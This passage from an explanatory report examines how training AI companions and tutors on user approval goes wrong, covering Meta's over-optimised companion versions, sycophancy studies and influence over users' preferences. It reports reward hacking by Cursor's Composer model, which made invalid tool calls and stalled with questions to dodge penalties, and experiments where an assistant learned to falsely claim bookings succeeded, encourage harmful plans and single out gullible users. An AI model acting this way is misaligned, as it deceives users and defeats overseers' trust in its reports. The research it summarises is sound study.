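| 12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The two best results, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. Meta states in its summary that seven of the eight versions improved on both measures, but version 8's breadth fell slightly, and only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 showed statistically clear gains on both. Some of the improvement also had little to do with training on feedback. Version 9 added image generation on request, which alone increased breadth by 1.7% in a separate comparison. Version 10 began sending images without being asked, which the team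 calls its main source of engagement.

Kirk and colleagues found that people's preference for warm, relationship-seeking models shrank a good deal over four weeks, so a seven-day comparison of companions could miss most of that change.

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user prompts, at 70.7%, but its win rate on internal prompts dropped to 43.7%. In the live test, breadth barely moved and depth fell by 2.9%. The team attributed these results to over-optimisation, meaning that the model had learned to produce replies that the reward model overrated on the kind of conversation it was trained on, without becoming more engaging to real people.

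This follows from training on an imperfect score. Suppose a program samples ten equally good replies and picks the one the reward model scores highest. The scores differ only because of the reward model's errors, so the program will always pick the most overrated reply. Reinforcement learning repeats such choices thousands of times, so the model gradually learns to produce replies that the reward model overrates, as well as better ones. As real improvements become harder to find, the reward model's errors account for more of the gain in score.

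Meta responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The team says versions 13 to 15 followed this rule and restored the gains. But version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts and the largest increase in breadth of any version, and version 11 had already done well at 66.5%. The evidence doesn't support 65% as a precise boundary.

The gap between the two win rates looks more informative. It was 27 percentage points for version 12, about 11 for version 14, and less than 6 for every other version. One failure is too few to establish a rule, but other developers could easily make the same comparison. A tutoring company could compare its reward model's scores on ordinary students' conversations with its scores on a separate set written by teachers, and hold back any version that improved sharply on one set and got worse on the other.

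The cause of version 12's failure is also less certain than Meta suggests. The team links it partly to excessive emojis, but its results show emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2% for version 10, which did well.

### Why Meta kept users' votes out of reinforcement learning

The preference model's reward came from paid annotators, and the chat model still over-optimised it. Meta's team judged predictions of users' behaviour to be even less suitable as a direct reward, because it had found four biases in them:

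- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question, then give one to the final answer. A model trained on their votes learns to write long answers instead of asking.
- Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. A model trained on those votes learns to flatter people, as in the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.
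- The ratio of positive to negative votes varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The reward model can predict votes by recognising the type of conversation, without assessing the quality of the reply.
- A user who was already pleased or annoyed tends to carry that feeling into the next vote. The reward model gives too much weight to the mood of earlier messages and too little to the latest reply.

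The second bias is much the same as the one that led Meta's general assistant to say goodbye. The first would be especially damaging to a tutor. When the student with the bracket problem answers a guiding question, she is halfway through learning the rule and has little reason to vote. If she then presses thumbs-up on the full explanation, the training data will contain a vote for the explanation but none for the question that prepared her for it.

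Using the predictions only to select examples reduces the danger but doesn't remove the classifier's biases. The program considers each user-signal score alongside other factors when choosing among sampled replies, and the chat model isn't trained for thousands of steps to maximise that score. But if the classifier gives flattering replies higher scores, the program will still select slightly more flattering examples in every round.

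None of the published measures shows whether users were better off. *CharacterFlywheel* describes the product as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but it reports nothing on loneliness, dependence, sleep, time with other people or regret. The closest measure is positive sentiment, which refers to the tone of the character's replies. The team describes safety checks at several stages, but its table of results by version gives no rate of safety violations. The 19.4% increase in depth could mean that people enjoyed themselves more or that they found it harder to stop, and the results don't show which.

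Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, because annotators flagged and corrected such replies while judging engagement. But version 7 solved only 50.5% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from. A company that gives its tutor a companion's personality should check that the tutor hasn't become worse at mathematics.

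### Learning from what users write and do

Jin and colleagues developed two ways of learning from the conversation itself rather than from votes. In User-Guided Rewrites, a model revises an answer using the user's follow-up message, and training treats the revision as better than the original. If a student replied "I don't see where the 6 comes from", the tutor would learn from an explanation that showed the missing step. User-Based Rewards are for requests that received no complaint. A language model summarises the user's earlier conversations as a persona, a short description of what that person likes. The program then samples 64 replies, and a reward model given the persona picks the best and worst to form a pair.

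Jin and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters by both methods. The persona method won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Rewriting raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that experiment were simulated. These simulated users pointed to a faulty step in a maths solution without correcting it, which is more precise feedback than most students give.

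The WildChat users were real people talking to ChatGPT. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, Jin and colleagues had Llama write new ones from the surrounding conversation, so the complaints in the training data were originally about different answers. The team also discarded any rewrite that its reward model scored below the original. They found such filtering essential, and it may help explain why their results are better than the mixed ones Liu and colleagues got with similar rewrites. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that an AI judge can miss the very errors a user points out, so the filter may also discard some good corrections.

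Personas reduce the problem of training every user's model on the majority's preferences, but they can also preserve a student's bad habits. If a persona records that a student "prefers complete solutions", the tutor would keep providing them.

Other developers train models on the work that users finish. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud eventually left in their files. The system records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has moved on, and treats whatever is now between those two passages as the correct completion. Another language model trims this completion to a suitable length. Programmers accepted 25.7% of suggestions before this training and 35.7% after it.

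This works because programmers are responsible for their code and usually know when it fails. A student's finished homework is a much worse target, since she may have copied it or got it wrong. The closest equivalent for an AI tutor is a message that a teacher who knows the subject has corrected before sending, as in the Eedi trial.

Training on users' behaviour can also be fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on live use in cycles of about five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs it through automatic tests and releases it if the results are good. In A/B tests, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely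 to stay in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, though the post gives no margins of error.

Short cycles keep the training data close to the current model's behaviour, which helped Meta too. But such frequent retraining also gives the model more opportunity to exploit any flaw in the reward. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of this reward hacking. In one, the flaw involved tool calls, the commands Composer often has to issue to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

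In the other case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits. Composer wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The company noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up model, by contrast, penalised clarifying questions. Neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking, so each pushed its model towards asking too many or too few.

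Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. Each hack then becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly. It is much less convincing for a tutor that gives a clear but wrong explanation, or for a companion that makes itself hard to leave, because their users may be satisfied. Five hours is also enough time to run automatic tests, but not to find out whether a student remembers a rule next week.

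### Training a tutor on students' success

The obvious alternative to training a tutor on approval is to reward replies that help students succeed. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) built a working version of this in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, though without real students.

At each point in a maths conversation, they collected candidate replies from human tutors and three language models. A separate model predicted the probability that the student's next answer would be correct, and GPT-4o graded each reply on accuracy, progress and guidance. The two scores made up a single reward:

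score = λ × predicted success + (1 − λ) × teaching grade

They set λ to 0.5, paired replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the pairs using direct preference optimisation.

For example, a student was calculating the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half-dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit per half-dozen itself and told the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked the student to divide $50 by 2. Both replies received the top teaching grade, but the student's predicted chance of answering correctly was 0.59 after GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 after the trained tutor's. Combining the grade and the prediction gives scores of about 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for the trained tutor.

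Across the whole test set, the trained tutor's average predicted success was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o, and the two tutors' teaching grades were almost the same. But the model that predicted students' success in the test had also supplied the training reward. Version 12 of Meta's companion model also scored well on the reward model used to train it. The predictor is only moderately accurate. Given one question a student got right and one a student got wrong, it would rank them correctly 76% of the time. GPT-3.5 also played the students in the conversations, so even a perfect predictor would be predicting a chatbot's success rather than a real student's.

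As a more independent check, two university students ranked 50 sets of replies without knowing the source of each reply. They judged the trained tutor's replies the most likely to lead to a correct answer, with an average rank of 1.75, compared with 2.13 for GPT-4o. But their rankings barely agreed (Kendall's tau was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings), so this is weak support.

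The reward also has a flaw that better data wouldn't fix. The tutor chooses the question the student has to answer, so it can increase predicted success either by explaining well or by asking something easier. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, and Scarlatos and colleagues found that most of the tutor's questions required more than simple arithmetic. But in an extreme case, the tutor could increase predicted success by asking the student with the bracket problem what 2 times 3 is. The teaching grade is meant to prevent this, but it generally fell as λ rose. Raising λ from 0.75 to 1 also didn't improve predicted success.

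Khan Academy's next-item correctness avoids this problem because the next question comes from the exercise, not the tutor. A company could use that result as the training reward or, better still, the result of a short test a week later. The company would have far fewer scores than if it counted thumbs-up, and each score would reflect a whole session rather than a single reply. It would also have to count students who gave up before the next question, because Khan Academy's measure leaves them out.

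## Why users' approval teaches a model to agree

Companies are tempted to add users' approval to the reward because delayed test scores are scarce for tutors and companions have no tests. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 included such a signal. Rewarding approval risks making a model sycophantic, because people often prefer agreement to correction. A reward model trained on their choices learns that preference along with their better ones, and reinforcement learning then strengthens it.

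In an invented example, a man cancels on a friend an hour before her birthday dinner because he is tired, and asks his AI companion whether he did anything wrong. The companion could answer candidly that she had reason to feel hurt, and suggest an apology. Or it could agree that he was right to put himself first. The main reward, which stands for helpfulness as trained raters judge it, is 0.8 for the candid reply and 0.6 for the agreeable one. A classifier trained on users' votes predicts a thumbs-up with probability 0.55 for the candid reply and 0.85 for the agreeable one. The company combines the two:

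total reward = main reward + w × probability of a thumbs-up

The agreeable reply scores 0.2 lower on the main reward and 0.3 higher on approval, so its total reward is higher when 0.3 × w exceeds 0.2, which means w above about 0.67. The last column of the table is calculated from the exact solution for RLHF, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives each reply half the time.

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid reply's total | Agreeable reply's total | Candid reply's share after training |
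|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 69% |
| 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 27% |

The harm starts long before the agreeable reply's reward overtakes the candid reply's. At w = 0.4, the candid reply still has the higher reward, but the agreeable one has risen from 12% to 31% of replies, even though most users in this example would have given the candid reply a thumbs-up. A larger β would reduce this shift (with β at 0.5, the candid share falls only from 60% to 45%), but it would also weaken whatever the model learns from the main reward.

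### What people's choices reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this preference in a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of those choices. Raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

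The same team tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still won 45% of the time. Bare corrections may therefore score low partly because they are curt, not only because they disagree with the user. A tutor that explains why 2(x + 3) isn't 2x + 3 should lose much less approval than one that only marks it wrong.

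Agreement is also often the right response, but many studies of sycophancy don't account for this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues graded how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used three datasets of human choices. HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues also used, comes from paid crowdworkers playing the role of users. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people vote between two models' answers. Community Alignment has annotators from five countries and aims to capture diverse values.

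| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The overall preference is weak, and much of it is for agreement with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. But the largest figure in the table should worry a companion company, because it comes from Chatbot Arena, the dataset most like a live product, and from the claims most like those people bring to a companion, such as the man's belief that he treated his friend fairly.

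*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude. Users rated conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions more favourably than average. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, so we can't conclude that they preferred the risky part.

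### How training turns a slight preference into a habit

With ties excluded, people in the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena comparisons chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of roughly 0.36. If two replies differed only in this way, ideal training with β at 0.1 would take a model from agreeing 50% of the time to 97%. Real training wouldn't go that far, but a weak preference in the data could still have a strong effect on the model.

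*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens. Training scales each reply's starting probability in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting behavior. Agreement with a user's false belief therefore becomes more common exactly when the starting model's agreeing replies have a higher average e^(r/β) than its correcting replies. If the starting model is nearly certain to correct the mistake, training has little agreement to amplify.

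A developer can't predict from average rewards alone whether training will make a model agree more often. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten agreeable replies. Nine of the ten each beat the correction 60% of the time, and the other, which is dangerously wrong, loses to it 99% of the time. The agreeable replies' average reward is slightly lower than the correction's. But if the model starts by agreeing half the time, spread evenly over those ten replies, training with β at 0.1 makes it agree 98% of the time, because training nearly eliminates the dangerous reply and makes the nine popular ones more common.

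Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The endorsements scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, sampling more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made the model agree more often. On the rest, the same procedure made it agree less often. Approval therefore teaches a model to correct the user on most of these questions, but to agree with the user's mistake on a large minority.

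However, most sycophancy may begin before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

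These results are compatible with the mechanism, since a model that already agrees most of the time has little room to agree more. The three models also learned from curated comparisons rather than from a product's thumbs-up button. And as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so those answers may have passed on people's taste for agreement. Still, a company that removes users' votes from the reward can't expect that alone to make its model candid.

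### What agreement does to the person

The best evidence that agreement changes people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and report that the models did so 49% more often than people. The test material included general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of them. The 49% is probably an average of differences in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated.

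They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an agreeable or a critical model over eight turns. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| Agreeable compared with critical replies | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
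|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, probably because people had already made up their minds. When participants were asked to write to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

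Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the model behind them more. In both the live chat and the first imagined-dispute experiment, they were 13% more willing to use it again. A company that chose between these two models by user approval would pick the one that left people less willing to apologise. The effects held across age groups and personalities, and telling participants that an AI had written the reply didn't reduce them.

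Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with criticism in their experiments, because they found that readers often took neutral replies as mild agreement. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from agreeable replies making people more certain and how much from critical replies making them less certain. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and the critical model may have talked some people out of a fair complaint.

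The results also don't show what happens with long-term use. Each participant had one exchange, and the "dependence" in the paper's title refers to their stated intention to return. Over time, people might tire of constant agreement, as participants in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial grew less keen on relationship-seeking models. Or they might come to expect agreement from everyone. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested longer use by randomly assigning people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks. The paper concludes that agreeable AI makes dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. Three weeks is still short compared with the months or years that some people keep a companion.

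### Memory makes agreement easier

A model that remembers its user has more of that user's views to agree with. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. They condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile, gave the profile to several models, and asked the models for advice on ten situations adapted from the same Reddit forum. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

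The profiles raised the rate of such replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Supplying the full conversations had a much smaller effect on the first three models, between 2 and 12 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the students. For Llama 4 Scout, even ChatGPT-generated conversations that contained nothing about the student raised agreement by 15 points.

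Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with 14 models and invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths and science slightly reduced agreement, so the added length wasn't the cause. Because the invented users were trying to elicit agreement, these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

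The way software saves memories can add to the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems on conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions. Sycophancy was up to 40% higher with these systems than when the models were given the original conversation. The main cause seemed to be that the systems saved short extracts from what users wrote and discarded the corrections. A tutor with such a memory might keep the note "expands 2(x + 3) as 2x + 3" but lose the explanation of why that is wrong.

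Bensal and colleagues propose three modest changes to a memory system, which greatly reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts. A company could also withhold the user's profile when a question has a factual answer. Knowing when to do so is difficult, and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) was designed to test this ability. For example, a tutor should use a student's past mistakes to choose which hint to give her, but her confidence in a wrong rule shouldn't affect whether the tutor corrects it.

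### When agreement is what the person needs

There is a reasonable case against training away all of this agreement. Someone whose mother has just died doesn't need a companion to point out flaws in how he describes the funeral. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected comments from ChatGPT users, some of whom defended its constant validation. One argued that it had clearly improved the life of a woman going through a divorce. Others complained that its praise was worthless because it praised everything.

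Approval also often reflects real quality. Raters reward truthfulness, and reward models score the correction higher on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested. Users also have good reason to like a reply that confirms a correct answer. If a company penalised every "yes", its tutor would start to quibble with correct answers.

The strongest objection is that a company acts paternalistically when it overrides its users' preferences. Adults may choose a comforting companion over an honest one, as they do with friends. The company's idea of good behaviour could also be narrow. Cheng and colleagues used a Reddit forum's verdict as their standard and warn that their results may reflect American norms. A user from a culture that expects more loyalty to parents, for example, might get repeated criticism for choices his own community would admire.

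This objection is strongest when users know what they are choosing. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the agreeable model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They seem to have wanted an outside opinion and believed they had received one, so giving them a candid answer doesn't override their preference. A company has much less reason to refuse a user who asks a companion to take his side for ten minutes while he vents. It has more reason if his next step would harm someone else, such as the friend who is owed an apology.

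A model can also be warm without agreeing. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply without changing its content. A warm, informal style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A companion could therefore sympathise with the man for being exhausted and still tell him that his friend deserved more notice. He would probably like this less than full agreement, but the reply would still be kind, and the paternalism objection is mostly about kindness.

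### Changing who rates, when and for what

Instructing raters is the most direct remedy. Of the three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, Community Alignment showed almost no preference for agreement, which suggests that instructions could help. But it also differs from the others in its prompts, models and annotators, so the comparison can't show that the instructions made the difference. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the bias, because a choice between two replies doesn't show whether the chosen one was better or just more agreeable. That seems too strong, given how much the bias varied between collections, but it is fair to conclude that collecting more votes of the same kind won't help.

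Sharma and colleagues tried the equivalent for a reward model. They added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it, and the replies it then selected were less sycophantic. But instructions can't give human raters knowledge they lack. Crowdworkers without internet access became less reliable at choosing the truth over a persuasive falsehood on the hardest misconceptions.

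Well-meant grading instructions can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for 20 appealing values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. A small Llama model trained with rules that emphasised these values gave unwarranted agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rules emphasised the opposite. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points by step 1,000. Randomly chosen values shifted the rate of unwarranted agreement in both directions. A companion company that tells its raters to reward "supportive" replies should say that support can include disagreement.

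With delayed ratings, the man would say a week later whether the advice had been good. None of the studies above tested this. In the worked example, approval outweighs the main reward once w exceeds 0.2 divided by the gap in approval, so a delay would help even if it only narrowed that gap. If the candid reply's approval rose to 0.65 after a week and the agreeable reply's fell to 0.75, approval would not outweigh the main reward until w exceeded 2. With w at 1, the model would give the candid reply 73% of the time instead of 27%.

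Whether approval would change in that way depends on what he learns during the week. A student who fails a test learns that her tutor's explanation was poor. But if the agreeable reply has convinced the man that he was right, he may not apologise, and when his friend stops calling he may blame her. His delayed rating would then favour the reply that led him to lose the friendship. Many users also wouldn't answer a week later, and those who had stopped using the product would be the hardest to reach.

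A separate accuracy reward is more promising for a tutor. In the worked example, adding 0.3 for a correct reply would restore the candid share to 88% even with w at 1. Automatic checks can supply that reward in maths, and a charming wrong answer would not earn it. No program can check whether someone owes a friend an apology, so a companion would get this protection only for factual claims.

Accuracy on ordinary problems may not carry over to conversations in which the user is wrong. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 agreed with users' stated opinions more often after a final stage of training on answers a program could check (93.5% of the time, up from 81.8%). It also abandoned correct answers under pressure slightly more often (67.9%, up from 63.8%). Another model, Tülu 3, barely changed after the same kind of training. A tutoring company should therefore include conversations in which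 a student insists on a wrong answer in its accuracy training, and reward the tutor for holding its position.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a reply endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the worked example, with w at 1, that penalty is 0.1, which equals the agreeable reply's lead. They haven't tested this minimal version, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method depends on software that can recognise both a false belief and an endorsement of it, and a model trained hard against that software may learn to agree in ways the software misses. The smallest penalty also only returns the candid reply to the 50% it started with. To do better, the company would need a larger penalty or more candid example answers.

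## When the model learns to influence the people who rate it

A sycophantic model wins approval by agreeing with the user's existing views. A model could also win approval by changing the user so that she wants what it offers. The goal "satisfy the user's preferences" then becomes ambiguous, because her preferences before and after the change may call for opposite behaviour.

### Which preferences should count

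Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every action with one fixed function. In their model, the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

In an invented example, Nadia has just moved to a new city. In January she asks her AI companion to remind her to go to choir practice every Thursday instead of chatting with her. The companion can do so, or it can persuade her to stay in and talk. By her January preferences, each reminder is worth +5 to her and each evening at home −5. But after three Thursdays at home, she has lost touch with the choir and grown used to the chats, so staying in is now worth +10 to her and a reminder −5. If the companion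 reminds her every week instead, her preferences don't change.

The table adds up twelve Thursdays.

| Preferences used to judge | Remind her every week | Persuade her to stay every week |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had in January | +60 | −60 |
| Those she has on each Thursday | +60 | +75 |
| Those she has at the end | +60 | +120 |

The reminders fit her earlier preferences, and persuasion fits her later ones. On reflection, she might prefer something else. If she could see how her spring turned out under each approach, she might want reminders for a month and then to be asked whether they were still helping.

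Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods already make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems trained on clicks use whatever preferences people have at each moment. RLHF comes closest to the last row, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. A single reply rarely changes anyone's preferences much, so the comparison fits a companion that talks to someone every evening better than it fits a rater comparing two answers.

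In Nadia's case, a developer could reduce the incentive by counting rewards over a shorter period. When rewards are judged by her preferences at each moment, persuasion produces a net gain only after more than nine Thursdays. But Carroll and colleagues show that shorter periods can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks today but loses trust later, and a system that counts only today's clicks doesn't measure that loss.

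Relying on the user's original preferences causes other problems. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man called Charlie. If he approved of his unhealthy thought patterns at the time, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Collecting new feedback might not help either, because once a system has changed what people want, their new ratings may confirm the change.

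A developer also can't forbid all influence. Suppose Nadia had asked for a weekly reminder to skip dinner, and the companion had talked her out of it. The numbers could be exactly the same, but most people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that mathematics alone can't always separate good influence from bad, so somebody has to make a moral judgement.

They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The strictest allows a system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. Nadia's April preferences rule out the reminders and her January preferences rule out persuasion, so the companion would have to avoid the subject. A tutor should meet this standard more easily, since few students later regret learning algebra.

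These examples show only that each objective can fail, and Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change without first settling the philosophical questions, and AI systems might learn similarly acceptable compromises.

### Training a model on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model trains on gameable feedback, meaning feedback the model can get by misleading, flattering or harming the person who gives it. The model mostly learned to exploit weaknesses that the simulated users had from the start. The experiment therefore tests a simpler problem than Nadia's, in which the companion changes her preferences.

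The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. In three of the four settings, the same model played the users and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the program labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on them with KTO, and used the new version in the next round. Most runs sampled 160 conversations per topic each round, so the assistant learned from about ten liked and ten disliked conversations on each topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations so that none would repeat.

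In *therapy talk*, each user described one of twelve problems, such as gambling, drinking or violence, and rewarded the assistant for supporting what they wanted to do. One user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling her pharmacy's medication to buy more. The trained assistant called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

In *booking help*, the assistant's booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by questioning whether New York was a good idea in that weather.

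In *advice on actions*, users were deciding whether to do something risky, such as gambling online or neglecting their medication. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the risk much more often. This setting is the closest to Nadia's, because the assistant's advice changed what happened to users before they gave their final rating.

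In *political questions*, the assistant inferred the user's views from the question. It often agreed with users before training, and afterwards it strongly endorsed even extreme opinions.

The original model had behaved well apart from this and some of its advice on risky actions, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

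### Singling out 2% of users

In those runs, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement. They repeated the experiment with a mix of gameable users, whose background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and others described as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice.

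To see why training can produce this result, suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

| Behaviour | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average rating by only 0.1, but it more than doubles the ratings from gameable users. If the model can distinguish gameable users from others, it can get those higher ratings without lowering its ratings from everyone else.

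Removing words such as "gullible" from the notes didn't prevent this. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The assistant learned to give harmful encouragement to users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called users gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful.

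In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could identify gameable users only from what they said later. After training, 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users were harmful. A company therefore can't assume that deleting sensitive details from a companion's memory will protect vulnerable people, or that only they will be harmed.

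Paid raters have an advantage over users. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, as Williams and colleagues point out, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A companion with a memory may have stored a lot of information about the user who rates it.

### Why standard tests missed the change

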